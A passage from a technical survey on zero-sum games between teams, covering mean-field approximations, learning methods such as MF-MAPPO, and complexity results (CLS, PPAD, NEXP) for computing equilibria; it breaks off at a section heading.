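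Checking only individual deviations also becomes almost pointless. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel note in *Nash Equilibria for Exchangeable Team against Team Games, their Mean Field Limit* (2022) that changing the strategies of finitely many members of an infinite team has no significant effect on the expected cost. Even a terrible plan can then be a Nash equilibrium, because no member can lower the team's expected cost alone.

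### A game between two distributions

In the model of Guan and colleagues, Blue has $N_1$ members and Red has $N_2$. The horizon and the sets of individual states and actions are finite. Let $\mu$ be Blue's mean field and let $\nu$ be Red's. A Blue member in state $x$ who takes action $u$ moves to state $x'$ with probability $f_t(x' \mid x,u,\mu,\nu)$, and Red's members follow a similar rule. At each stage, Blue receives a reward $r_t(\mu,\nu)$ from Red. Every member sees its own state and both mean fields, but not the states of individual teammates or opponents. Members randomise independently, and teammates may use different strategies.

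Guan and colleagues first solve a simpler game in which both teams are infinite and all members of a team use the same strategy. Each team's coordinator sees $\mu$ and $\nu$ and chooses one prescription for all its members. If Blue's prescription is $\pi$, its next mean field is

$$\mu'(x') = \sum_x \mu(x) \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, f_t(x' \mid x,u,\mu,\nu).$$

The two mean fields take the place of the common information belief. Everyone sees them, so the members can always follow their coordinator's strategy.

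The next mean field contains no randomness, so choosing a prescription amounts to choosing a distribution from the *reachable set*, which contains every mean field the team can produce at the next stage. Write $\mathcal R_\mu$ and $\mathcal R_\nu$ for the two teams' reachable sets, which depend on the current mean fields. After the last stage there is nothing left to choose, so $\underline J_T = r_T$. Working backwards from there, the lower value is

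$$\underline J_t(\mu,\nu) = r_t(\mu,\nu) + \max_{\mu' \in \mathcal R_\mu}\ \min_{\nu' \in \mathcal R_\nu}\ \underline J_{t+1}(\mu',\nu').$$

Reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum gives the upper value. Once Blue has chosen its target distribution $\mu'$, it can solve a linear program to find a prescription that produces $\mu'$. Searching over targets is easier than searching over prescriptions because a target has fewer free probabilities. With ten individual states and five actions, a target has nine, compared with 40 for a prescription.

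### Opponents who assign different roles

Blue can have all its members use the same strategy, but it cannot assume that Red will do the same. Suppose Red has 1,000 cars in the north and orders 400 specific cars to move and the rest to stay. If each of the 1,000 cars instead moved with probability 0.4, about the same number would move.

The same averaging works for any set of individual strategies. For each state, one takes the average of the action probabilities used by the members in that state. Guan and colleagues prove that the mean field this common rule would produce in the infinite limit is close to the one the real team produces. If $k$ is the number of individual states and $N$ the size of the team, the expected distance is at most

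$$\frac{k}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

The distance here is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For 10,000 cars and two streets, the bound is 0.01. A large team can therefore use a common rule to approximate almost any distribution it could reach by giving its members different roles.

This helps only if small differences between distributions have small effects on the rewards. Guan and colleagues assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are *Lipschitz*, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the mean fields. They then work backwards to show that the value functions are Lipschitz too.

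The final guarantee combines two comparisons. Blue's strategy from the infinite game does almost as well in the finite game as the infinite game's lower value, whatever strategies Red's members use. That lower value is in turn almost as high as anything Blue could guarantee in the finite game, even by giving its own members different roles. Blue's total loss from using the simpler strategy is therefore at most

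$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{\min\{N_1,N_2\}}}.$$

Halving this bound requires making the smaller team four times as large. The constant $C$ depends on the length of the game but not on the team sizes. The proof's Lipschitz constant for the value function at least doubles with each extra stage, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in a long game.

### What smaller teams lose by acting alike

In Guan and colleagues' second example, Blue wants a fraction $1/\sqrt2$ of its members, about 71 per cent, to be at the first node after one move. The further Blue is from this target, the more easily Red's members can move to where Red wants them.

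Suppose Blue has three members, all at the first node. The strategy from the infinite game tells each to stay with probability 0.707. The fraction that stays matches the target on average, but all three stay with probability 0.354, and at least two leave with probability 0.207. A Red member who tries to move then succeeds with probability 0.518. If Blue instead orders two members to stay and the third to leave, exactly two thirds stay, and the Red member's chance falls to 0.016.

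This advantage fades as Blue grows. The Red member's chance of success depends on the squared distance from the target, so under the common rule it is about $2.07/N_1$ for a large Blue team, or about 0.02 with 100 members. In this example, the loss shrinks faster than the general bound guarantees.

Without the Lipschitz assumption, the loss may not shrink as the teams grow. Suppose Blue earns 1 if exactly a fraction $1/\sqrt3$ of its members are at the first node, and 0 otherwise. An infinite team can always achieve this, but a finite team never can, because the fraction of its members at a node is always rational and $1/\sqrt3$ is irrational. The infinite game is therefore worth 1 to Blue, and every finite version is worth 0.

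### When size can replace a shared coin

Small teams may need to randomise jointly for an equilibrium to exist. Sanjari and colleagues find that large teams don't need to in a class of *exchangeable* games, where swapping the actions of two teammates doesn't change any team's cost. One possible application is a large network of sensors that reports to a central station while a network of jammers interferes.

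For finite teams, an equilibrium provably exists if teammates can act on a shared coin toss. This equilibrium treats teammates interchangeably on average, but they may still end up in different roles. For example, two cars can toss a coin to decide which goes north and which goes south. When teams are infinitely large, there is an equilibrium in which all members of a team use the same strategy and randomise independently. For a class of these games, the same strategies are also an approximate equilibrium between large finite teams.

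The proof uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The two cars always make opposite choices, but not every pair in a large team can. If all pairs among $N$ members have the same correlation, that correlation must be at least $-1/(N-1)$. By this theorem, an infinite exchangeable team behaves as if it drew one rule at random and every member then followed that rule independently. Against fixed opponents, the team can skip the draw and always use the best rule. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) studies policies of this kind for a single team without an opponent.

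When opponents can adapt, however, the draw may be what keeps them guessing. A large team can sometimes replace it by splitting up. Instead of tossing a coin between "all north" and "all south", a fleet can send half its cars each way. If its reward is a concave function of its own distribution, the split earns at least as much as the coin does on average, whatever the opponents do. Guan and colleagues prove that the infinite game has a value if two conditions hold:

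- The reward is concave in the maximising team's mean field and convex in the minimising team's.
- Each member's next state depends only on its own state and action.

Splitting up can also be the wrong response. Suppose fractions $m$ of Blue's cars and $n$ of Red's go north, Blue earns $(m-n)^2$ from Red, and Red is large enough to choose any fraction. If Blue's $N$ cars randomise separately, Red can set $n$ to the expected value of $m$. Blue then earns on average only the variance of $m$, which is at most $1/(4N)$. This bound is $1/8$ for two cars and $1/400$ for 100 cars. If Blue instead uses one shared coin flip to send all its cars the same way, it earns at least $1/4$ on average, however many cars it has.

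In this game, a larger team needs a shared coin more, because separate coin tosses make its split between directions more predictable. If Red commits first, it does best to split evenly, and Blue earns $1/4$ by sending all its cars in one direction. The duality gap therefore approaches $1/4$ as Blue grows, and there is no team Nash equilibrium with separate coins.

This does not contradict the result of Sanjari and colleagues. Guan and colleagues point out that the proof relies on each team's best replies forming a convex set. Here they do not, because if Red splits evenly, Blue's best replies are "all north" and "all south", but an even split between them earns nothing.

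Convexity can also fail because of how members move between nodes. In Guan and colleagues' first numerical example, Blue makes up 60 per cent of all members and wants as many of its members as possible at the second node after two moves. The reward is the fraction of Blue's members there, so it is both concave and convex. The members' transitions depend on how many members of each team are at their node, so the value function after the first move is not concave in Blue's distribution. When 96 per cent of Blue and 4 per cent of Red start at the first node, the lower value is 0.5298 and the upper value is 0.5384. Because these values differ, the infinite game has no equilibrium, although the gap is less than one per cent of Blue's members.

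This gap would close if the coordinators could secretly draw their prescriptions at random, because the value function is continuous and the reachable sets are compact. Lambrecht and Laurière (2025), in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games*, allow this kind of randomisation for any finite number of infinitely large teams. A central planner draws a rule for the whole team, and each member then draws its own action from that rule. They prove that a stationary equilibrium exists in discounted games with compact state and action spaces, under further technical conditions. Random shocks may affect one member, one team or everyone, so the mean fields can remain random even when the teams are infinitely large. They do not prove that the equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium for finite teams.

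### More than two teams

Subramanian and colleagues extend the mean-field approach to several teams whose interests need not be directly opposed. Members see their own state and all the teams' mean fields, and teammates use the same strategy but randomise independently. Let $z$ be the list of current mean fields. Each team's coordinator chooses a prescription $\gamma$ to minimise

$$\ell^i_t(z,\gamma) + \mathbb E\big[V^i_{t+1}(z')\big],$$

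where $\ell^i_t$ is the average cost of its members at this stage, $V^i_{t+1}$ is its future cost, and $z'$ is the next list of mean fields if the other teams follow their equilibrium strategies. The solution is a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. Strategies ignore earlier mean fields and remain optimal from every possible $z$, including one that only a deviation could produce.

A team of $N$ members with $k$ individual states has at most $(N+1)^k$ possible mean fields, so their number grows only polynomially with team size. In the infinite limit, the expectation also disappears because $z'$ is certain. Subramanian and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the infinite game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite one, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is now the size of the smallest team. They assume that the infinite game has an equilibrium and that its costs are Lipschitz.

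Their equilibrium also rules out fewer deviations than a full team Nash equilibrium does. Teammates may deviate together, but only by all switching to the same new strategy. In the example with three Blue members, they therefore cannot use the profitable plan in which two stay and one leaves.

### Learning with thousands of members

Guan and colleagues solved their examples by dividing each team's possible distributions into 500 bins. This was feasible because each member had only two states. With ten states and probabilities in steps of 0.1, each team has 92,378 distributions, and two teams have about 8.5 billion possible pairs of distributions.

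Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, use neural networks instead. Their method, MF-MAPPO, adapts *proximal policy optimisation*, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the strategy. Each team has two networks:

- The *actor* turns a member's own state and the two mean fields into action probabilities. All teammates use the same actor.
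- The *critic* estimates the team's future reward from the two mean fields alone, and the method uses these estimates to improve the actor.

Neither network needs more inputs as the teams grow. The method learns from simulations of finite teams, so it doesn't need an exact formula for how the mean fields change. Jeloka and colleagues prove that the exact best common strategy for the finite game again has a loss at most proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ against opponents with different roles, where $N$ is the size of the smaller team. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that strategy.

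The first test of the method was a version of rock-paper-scissors with a known solution. Each team member holds rock, paper or scissors, and at each stage can keep it or switch from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock. The reward is the average result when members of the two teams meet at random. Blue starts with all rock and Red with all paper. Red's best first move is to switch a third of its members to scissors. Blue then loses $1/3$ at that stage whether its members keep rock or switch to paper. After that, both teams can spread evenly over the three choices, and neither gains anything more.

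The trained teams produced an average reward of $-0.331$, close to the correct value of $-1/3$. Three adaptations of standard learning methods scored between $-0.342$ and $-0.313$. An earlier method for large competing teams, DDPG-MFTG, gave Blue 3.774, far more than a competent Red team would allow. It also took almost 61 hours to train, compared with a little over two hours for MF-MAPPO.

The score alone is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because against the best Red strategy, Blue gets $-1/3$ from its first move whichever option its members choose. The teams' movements are more informative. The MF-MAPPO teams followed the calculated path and spread evenly over the three choices, while the DDPG-MFTG teams did not. Strategies trained with 1,000 agents also worked for larger populations, where the distributions varied less from run to run.

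In a second test, 100 Blue members tried to reach target cells on a grid while 100 Red members tried to block them. A member was more likely to be put out of action in a cell where the other team outnumbered its own. Jeloka and colleagues trained both teams with each of the five methods and played every Blue team against every Red team. MF-MAPPO's Blue team scored between 76 and 86, the highest of any Blue team against each Red team. Its Red team held the Blue teams from the three adapted methods to 36, 54 and 62, their lowest scores against any Red team. DDPG-MFTG's Blue team scored 0 against every Red team.

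In a third test, Red was a virus and Blue was a population trying to stay healthy and reach hospitals. MF-MAPPO again produced the best Blue team against every opponent. Its Red team was also the best, except against the weak Blue team from DDPG-MFTG. These tournaments compare the methods only with each other, so an opponent trained specifically to beat an MF-MAPPO team might still find a weakness.

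On a larger grid, members using the same strategy took on different roles. In one run, the Blue team moved towards one target and then switched to another after luring the Red team away. In another run, Blue divided into groups that headed for different targets, and Red split up to block both routes. A common strategy allows this because members in different cells have different individual states, and even members in the same cell can draw different actions.

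In all these tests, team members saw both mean fields exactly. In a further experiment, they saw only nearby opponents and had to estimate the rest of the opposing team's distribution. Teammates exchanged estimates over several rounds and corrected them to fit what each could see. To limit the effect of errors, Jeloka and colleagues added a training penalty for strategies that react sharply to small changes in the mean fields. They prove that if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution, the total reward changes by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks as the teams grow.

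More communication made the results more consistent but did not clearly improve the average. With three rounds of messages, the total reward differed from its value under full information by an average of 4.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 6.1). With twelve rounds, the average difference was 4.53 (3.7 to 5.4).

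## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

The training methods for large teams are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Better methods may not fix this, because for some games between teams there is probably no fast way to find one. A fast method is one that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power, such as the cube, of the length of the game's description. Complexity theory sorts problems by whether such a method exists and, where none is known, by the kind of search they require.

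### Searches that must succeed

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, checking that a school timetable has no clashes is easy, but finding such a timetable may be hard, and there may be none. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

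A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium. The class PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution because a path must end. In one such problem, a network has $2^n$ points, and each point has at most one arrow entering it and at most one leaving it. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. The path from the given point cannot loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere, but it may have almost $2^n$ steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that need not be zero-sum is PPAD-complete.

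CLS, short for continuous local search, covers the same task, except that every point also has a score, which rises along each arrow. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, use this version as their starting point. An algorithm can search by repeatedly moving to a point with a higher score, although this may still take exponentially many steps. Every problem in CLS is also in PPAD, so a PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as a CLS-complete one. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, cite results from cryptography as evidence that both classes contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm.

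### How accurate the answer has to be

A computer cannot always write down an equilibrium exactly. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) constructs a game between two teammates and one opponent in which the only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities. Algorithms therefore search for an *$\varepsilon$-approximate* Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone.

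The difficulty depends on how small $\varepsilon$ must be. If $\varepsilon$ may be *exponentially small*, a fast algorithm must compute each extra digit of accuracy with little extra running time. An *inverse-polynomial* error shrinks like $1/n^c$ as the size $n$ of the game grows, for some fixed power $c$. A *constant* error, such as one per cent of the payoff range, is the same for games of every size. An algorithm whose running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ is fast enough for inverse-polynomial and constant errors, but far too slow for ten-digit accuracy, which would multiply its running time by $10^{20}$.

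In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues completed the following map for one-shot zero-sum games in which teammates randomise independently:

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, by linear programming | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more on each side | PPAD-complete | Inverse-polynomial |

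A one-shot game is a stochastic game that ends after one stage, so stochastic games between such teams are at least as hard.

### Why a single opponent makes the search easier

When a team faces one opponent, an algorithm can compute the opponent's most harmful reply to any team strategy, and so the team's worst-case cost. This cost serves as the score in CLS. The members can make small changes to their strategies that lower it, until no small change lowers it further. By the same argument that von Stengel and Koller used for the TME, the opponent then has a mixture of most harmful replies against which no member can gain by changing strategy alone. The team's strategy and this mixture form a Nash equilibrium.

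The argument fails against an opposing team. The mixture it requires might be "both north" half the time and "both south" the other half, which two opponents cannot produce by randomizing independently.

Even against a single opponent, the number of improvements can be very large. The 2025 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues proves that the problem is already CLS-complete for two teammates. The proof starts from a game without an opponent, in which two players have the same payoffs and must use the same mixed strategy at equilibrium. Finding such a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete, although finding an equilibrium without the symmetry requirement is easy, because the players can pick the best entry in the payoff table. The proof then adds an opponent who profits whenever the teammates' strategies differ, so an equilibrium of the new game gives a symmetric equilibrium of the original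 one.

CLS-completeness rules out only algorithms that stay fast when the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small. For larger errors, algorithms for a team against one opponent run in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

### From games to min-max optimisation

In *min-max optimisation*, one side chooses $x$ to lower a function $f(x,y)$ while the other chooses $y$ to raise it. For difficult functions, the usual goal is to find a *first-order stationary point*, where neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by moving a little in any allowed direction.

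A zero-sum game between teams has this form, with the members' mixed strategies as the variables. The expected payoff is linear in each member's own probabilities, so a member who cannot gain from a small change cannot gain from a large one. The stationary points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria. These equilibria need not be team Nash equilibria, because the payoff is generally not linear when several members change their strategies together.

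With only one side, gradient descent finds a stationary point in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni showed in 2026 that this is not possible in general when two sides have opposing objectives, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Their functions were more complicated than the payoffs of a small game, so turning them into a game between two pairs of players took further work.

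### The proof for two against two

Anagnostides and colleagues start with two PPAD-hard problems. In *PureCircuit*, one has to label every node in a network of logic gates as 0, 1 or undetermined. A NOR gate must output 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both its outputs. If its input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Every node is the output of some gate, so the network contains loops, and one cannot calculate the labels from beginning to end.

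An instance of *LinVI*, a linear variational inequality, consists of a matrix $D$ and a vector $c$. A solution is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 such that, for each $i$, either $(Dz+c)_i$ is close to 0, or it is positive and $z_i$ is close to 0, or it is negative and $z_i$ is close to 1. The proof builds a game from one instance of each problem so that every approximate equilibrium gives a solution to at least one of them. One solution is enough because any problem in PPAD can be written in either form.

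Each node of the circuit becomes a gap between two lists of numbers. The minimising team controls $x$ and the maximising team controls $y$. A squared distance of at most $3n$ stands for the label 0, a squared distance of at least $3n+1$ stands for 1, and anything in between is undetermined. The gate that feeds the node also controls a switch. When the switch is on, it adds the payoff term

$$(Dx+c)\cdot(x-y).$$

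This term pushes $x$ and $y$ in the same direction, and they can settle close together only if $x$ solves LinVI. Otherwise, the gap between them stays wide and the node has value 1. When the switch is off, the gap closes and the node has value 0.

The gates that use a gap as input also change it. The minimising team closes the gap if a payoff rises with the distance, and the maximising team closes it if the payoff falls with the distance. To counter this, the proof gives each node $n^{16}$ copies of the lists and adds a different fixed correction to each copy. However strong the gates' effect is, the corrections nearly cancel it in some of the copies, and these copies alone keep the total distance large enough.

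A squared distance cannot be a payoff in a game, because expected payoffs must be linear in each player's own probabilities. The proof replaces it with $(x-y)\cdot(x'-y')$, where $x'$ and $y'$ are duplicates of $x$ and $y$. A *COPY gadget* keeps each duplicate close to its original. For $x$ and $x'$, the gadget is a player on the maximising team who can pick any position in the two lists and bet on which list has the larger entry there. The stakes are high enough to force the minimising team to keep $x$ and $x'$ almost identical. The gadget for $y$ and $y'$ is the same with the teams reversed.

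A maximising player with three options acts as the NOR gate. If $V_u$ and $V_v$ are the squared distances at the two input nodes, the options pay

$$K\left(V_u-3n-\tfrac12\right),\qquad K\left(V_v-3n-\tfrac12\right),\qquad H_w,$$

where $H_w$ is the linking payoff of the output node and $K$ is so large that $H_w$ always lies between $-K/100$ and $K/100$. If both inputs read 0, the first two options lose at least $K/2$. The player chooses the third, which turns on the output's switch. If either input reads 1, that input's option earns at least $K/2$, and the switch stays off.

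Two more players form the PURIFY gate. One compares the input's distance with $3n+\tfrac14$ and the other with $3n+\tfrac34$. An undetermined distance can be close to at most one of these thresholds, so at least one player gives a clear answer.

### Fitting the construction into four players

At this stage the payoff contains products of three variables that belong to the same team, such as a gate player's probability multiplied by entries of $y$ and $y'$. A team of two cannot produce such products, because each member contributes at most one factor. The proof first rewrites every product as a sum of cubes:

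$$abc = \tfrac16\left[(a+b+c)^3-(a+b)^3-(a+c)^3-(b+c)^3+a^3+b^3+c^3\right].$$

It then replaces each cube with straight lines. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the curve $t^3$ lies above all its tangents, and the highest tangent at any point is close to the curve. For example, with tangents at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the highest at $t = 0.6$ is the tangent at 0.5, which gives 0.2, while $t^3$ is 0.216. A new maximising player chooses the tangent and is rewarded for choosing the highest. For cubes with a minus sign, a minimising player chooses instead. The payoff is now a probability times a linear expression, so it has only products of two variables. With enough tangents, its slopes are close to those of the original payoff, and an approximate stationary point of one is an approximate stationary point of the other.

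The game still has a great many players, each with its own small strategy. In the last step, one member of each team takes over all these strategies. That member draws one action from a long list with a block for each original player, and the probabilities within a block represent that player's mixed strategy. This works only if every block is equally likely. To enforce this, a member of the other team tries to guess the block, as in matching pennies, so a player who favours one block loses heavily.

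The second member of each team holds another copy of the list, which another COPY gadget keeps consistent with the first. A product of two variables on the same team then becomes a product of one probability from each teammate. In the resulting two-against-two game, an approximate Nash equilibrium gives a solution of PureCircuit or LinVI.

### Pairwise payoffs and symmetric teams

The four-player game is also *polymatrix*, meaning that each pair of players plays a separate two-player game and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in these games. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium for any number of players. Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis showed in 2011 that the problem becomes PPAD-hard with three teams if teammates play coordination games with each other and zero-sum games with everyone else, but they left the two-team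 case open.

Hollender and colleagues first proved that the two-team problem is CLS-hard, even if every player has only two actions and the members of one team do not interact with each other. With such *independent adversaries*, the problem is also in CLS. The opponents' payoffs depend only on their separate probabilities, so separate draws can replace any joint mixture, and the hill-climbing argument for a single opponent still applies. This argument also gives a simple gradient-descent algorithm whose running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The 2026 proof shows that the problem is PPAD-complete when both teams have internal coordination games.

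In 2025 Anagnostides and colleagues proved an intermediate result about *symmetric* games, in which swapping the two teams' strategies reverses the payoff. These games always have an equilibrium in which both teams use the same strategies, but they showed that finding one to within inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-complete when each team has three players. If a learning method starts both teams from the same strategies and updates them by the same rule, their strategies stay identical, so the method cannot always converge in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved that fast. The 2026 result is not limited to such methods.

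An equilibrium in which the teams use clearly different strategies may not exist. In symmetric min-max problems, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is such an equilibrium or whether both sides use nearly the same strategy in every approximate equilibrium.

These game results also add to what is known about min-max optimisation. Finding a stationary point is PPAD-complete even when $f$ is a quadratic polynomial. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when each side chooses a single number, the problem is still CLS-hard at exponentially small error for general smooth functions. A deterministic algorithm that can only query the values and slopes of $f$ needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries.

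### When the team wants its best guarantee

A Nash equilibrium may be worth very little to a team, as in match-and-evade when everyone chooses 0. The TME is the best Nash equilibrium for a team facing one opponent, but finding it is NP-hard. Allowing approximate answers does not help, as Hollender and colleagues recall. Hill-climbing can miss the TME because it stops at a strategy that small changes cannot improve, even if a better one exists.

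When teammates can coordinate their random choices with a shared coin, linear programming finds a TMECor of a one-shot game with a complete payoff table in time polynomial in the size of the table. If two fleets have two cars each and every car has ten actions, each fleet has 100 joint actions, so the table has 100 rows and 100 columns. For these games, it is easier to find strategies from which no team can gain by deviating than independently randomised strategies from which no single player can gain by deviating.

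The advantage depends on having the complete payoff table. In a polymatrix game with 30 cars in each fleet and two actions per car, about 7,000 numbers describe all the payoffs, but each fleet has over a billion joint actions.

Game trees raise a similar difficulty, because the number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Finding a TMECor on a game tree is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues consider games in which both sides are teams, or equivalently forgetful players. They show that, with joint randomisation, finding a strategy with the best guarantee is complete for $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could also get instant answers to questions in NP. Here the questions are about the opposing team's best reply.

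When teammates randomise independently, deciding whether they have separate strategies that together guarantee a given payoff against every strategy of the other team is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class at least as hard as NP. Problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ ask whether some choice works against every possible reply, and even checking a proposed choice may require solving a hard problem.

### One team can already be harder

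Stochastic games with private observations are hard even without an opponent. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for one cooperative team of two, a problem called the Dec-POMDP, is NEXP-complete when the horizon is finite. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Unlike PPAD-hard or NP-hard problems, NEXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A game between two teams is at least as hard, since it becomes a Dec-POMDP when the opposing team has only one action.

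The complexity class is higher because the description of the problem is shorter. A game tree lists every possible history, whereas the description of a stochastic game lists only states, observations and transition probabilities. That description may fit on a page even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

### What hardness means in practice

All these classifications describe how the worst cases behave as games grow, so a particular game may still be easy. Match-and-evade, for example, took only a simple calculation to solve. The games in the two-against-two proof are highly artificial. For a LinVI problem with only ten unknowns, the proof's formulas require $10^{16}$ copies of the lists at every node and an error below $10^{-39}$.

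The results imply that no learning method can reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-against-two game in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. A more powerful computer or a better-tuned learning rate would not change this. Anagnostides and colleagues see this hardness as an explanation for earlier findings that several natural learning methods fail to converge in such games.

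A team can get around this difficulty by using a shared coin if it has one, accepting a larger error, or exploiting the structure of its own game. In tests on standard team games, Carminati and colleagues computed equilibria much faster than earlier methods when teammates had nearly the same information.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds make a more precise statement than membership of a class, and many of these relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with three variables each. It held that for $n$ variables the running time must grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that run in time

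$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is a small improvement for realistic sizes. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables and falls to $0.66n$ only at about $10^{30}$ variables.

The refutation does not affect the completeness results for CLS, PPAD, $\Delta_2^P$, $\Sigma_2^P$ or NEXP, or the NP-hardness results, because none of them assumed ETH. It does affect a bound by Carminati and colleagues, who used ETH to show that no algorithm for forgetful players can run in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the size of the game tree, where $k$ measures how much information the player can forget and $f$ is any function. The bound applied even to a single player with no opponent.

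*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rescue many results of this general kind by replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. If it holds, a problem that ETH would have shown to be unsolvable in time $2^{o(k)}$ typically still cannot be solved in time $2^{k^{1-\delta}}$. But this method rules out particular running times, whereas the bound of Carminati and colleagues rules out every function of $k$, so that bound needs a different assumption.

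The version for PPAD, called *PPAD-ETH*, has held up better. Under PPAD-ETH, solving the path-following problem takes time $2^{n}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where $n$ is the length of the network's description. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new algorithms save only such factors, so they do not directly contradict it. A proposed end of a path is easy to check, so one can write the search for it as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size. A 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to disprove the Satisfiability Hypothesis would therefore disprove PPAD-ETH too.

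### What is open at constant error

PPAD-ETH is the basis for what researchers know about constant errors. Aviad Rubinstein used it in 2016 to show that, below some constant error, two-player general-sum games require *quasi-polynomial* time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^9$ for an algorithm that takes $n^3$. Deng and colleagues extend the bound to every constant error below the full payoff range, provided the game has enough players. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) relies on the same assumption for discounted stochastic games and concludes that a quasi-polynomial algorithm is about the best one can hope for.

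None of these bounds covers zero-sum games between teams of fixed size, because the constructions need players whose interests are not split into two opposed sides. Anagnostides and colleagues list this case as an important open question. Their proof cannot settle it because it needs an error that shrinks as the game grows. In the closest result, from 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues showed, under additional assumptions, that finding symmetric stationary points of symmetric min-max problems is hard at constant error.

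Quasi-polynomial time is enough to find an equilibrium to within any constant error. *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for games whose payoffs are polynomials of fixed degree and stay within a fixed range. It lists about $n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ candidate strategies, chosen so that every possible strategy has almost the same relevant payoffs as one on the list, and checks them all. Known polynomial-time methods are much less accurate. For four-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, combining the general results that Deng and colleagues review gives an error just above $2/3$. Nobody knows whether two-against-two games have a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant error.

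The *PCP-for-PPAD* conjecture of 2016, for which OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, may help settle the question. It states that PureCircuit-like problems remain PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) shows, for a market model, how such a result can raise the error in a hardness proof from an amount that shrinks with the size of the problem to a constant. Doing the same for two competing pairs would require gadgets that encode a whole circuit in a four-player game and lose only a constant amount of accuracy.

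## Can teams learn an equilibrium when everyone sees the state?

If every player sees the current state, nobody has to guess what a teammate knows, and a strategy can be a short table with one mixed action for each state. Players can start with arbitrary strategies and improve them through repeated play. Whether they are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time depends largely on whether they face one opponent or another team.

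### Why players learn separately

If each team has a hidden shared coin, we can treat the team as a single player who chooses joint actions. Shapley's recursion then applies unchanged and gives the value of the game. Players don't need to know the rules in advance. In 1994 Michael Littman introduced *minimax-Q learning*, which *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) describes as a version of Shapley's method that works without a model of the game.

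The difficulty is the number of joint actions. Ten cars with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. A game between two such fleets needs a payoff table with about 95 trillion entries for each state. If each car keeps its own policy, a fleet needs only 50 probabilities per state. An eleventh car would multiply a fleet's joint actions by five but add only five probabilities per state.

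Separate policies are also the only option for teammates without a shared source of randomness. Most methods that learn separate policies search for a Nash equilibrium rather than a team Nash equilibrium.

### A team against one opponent

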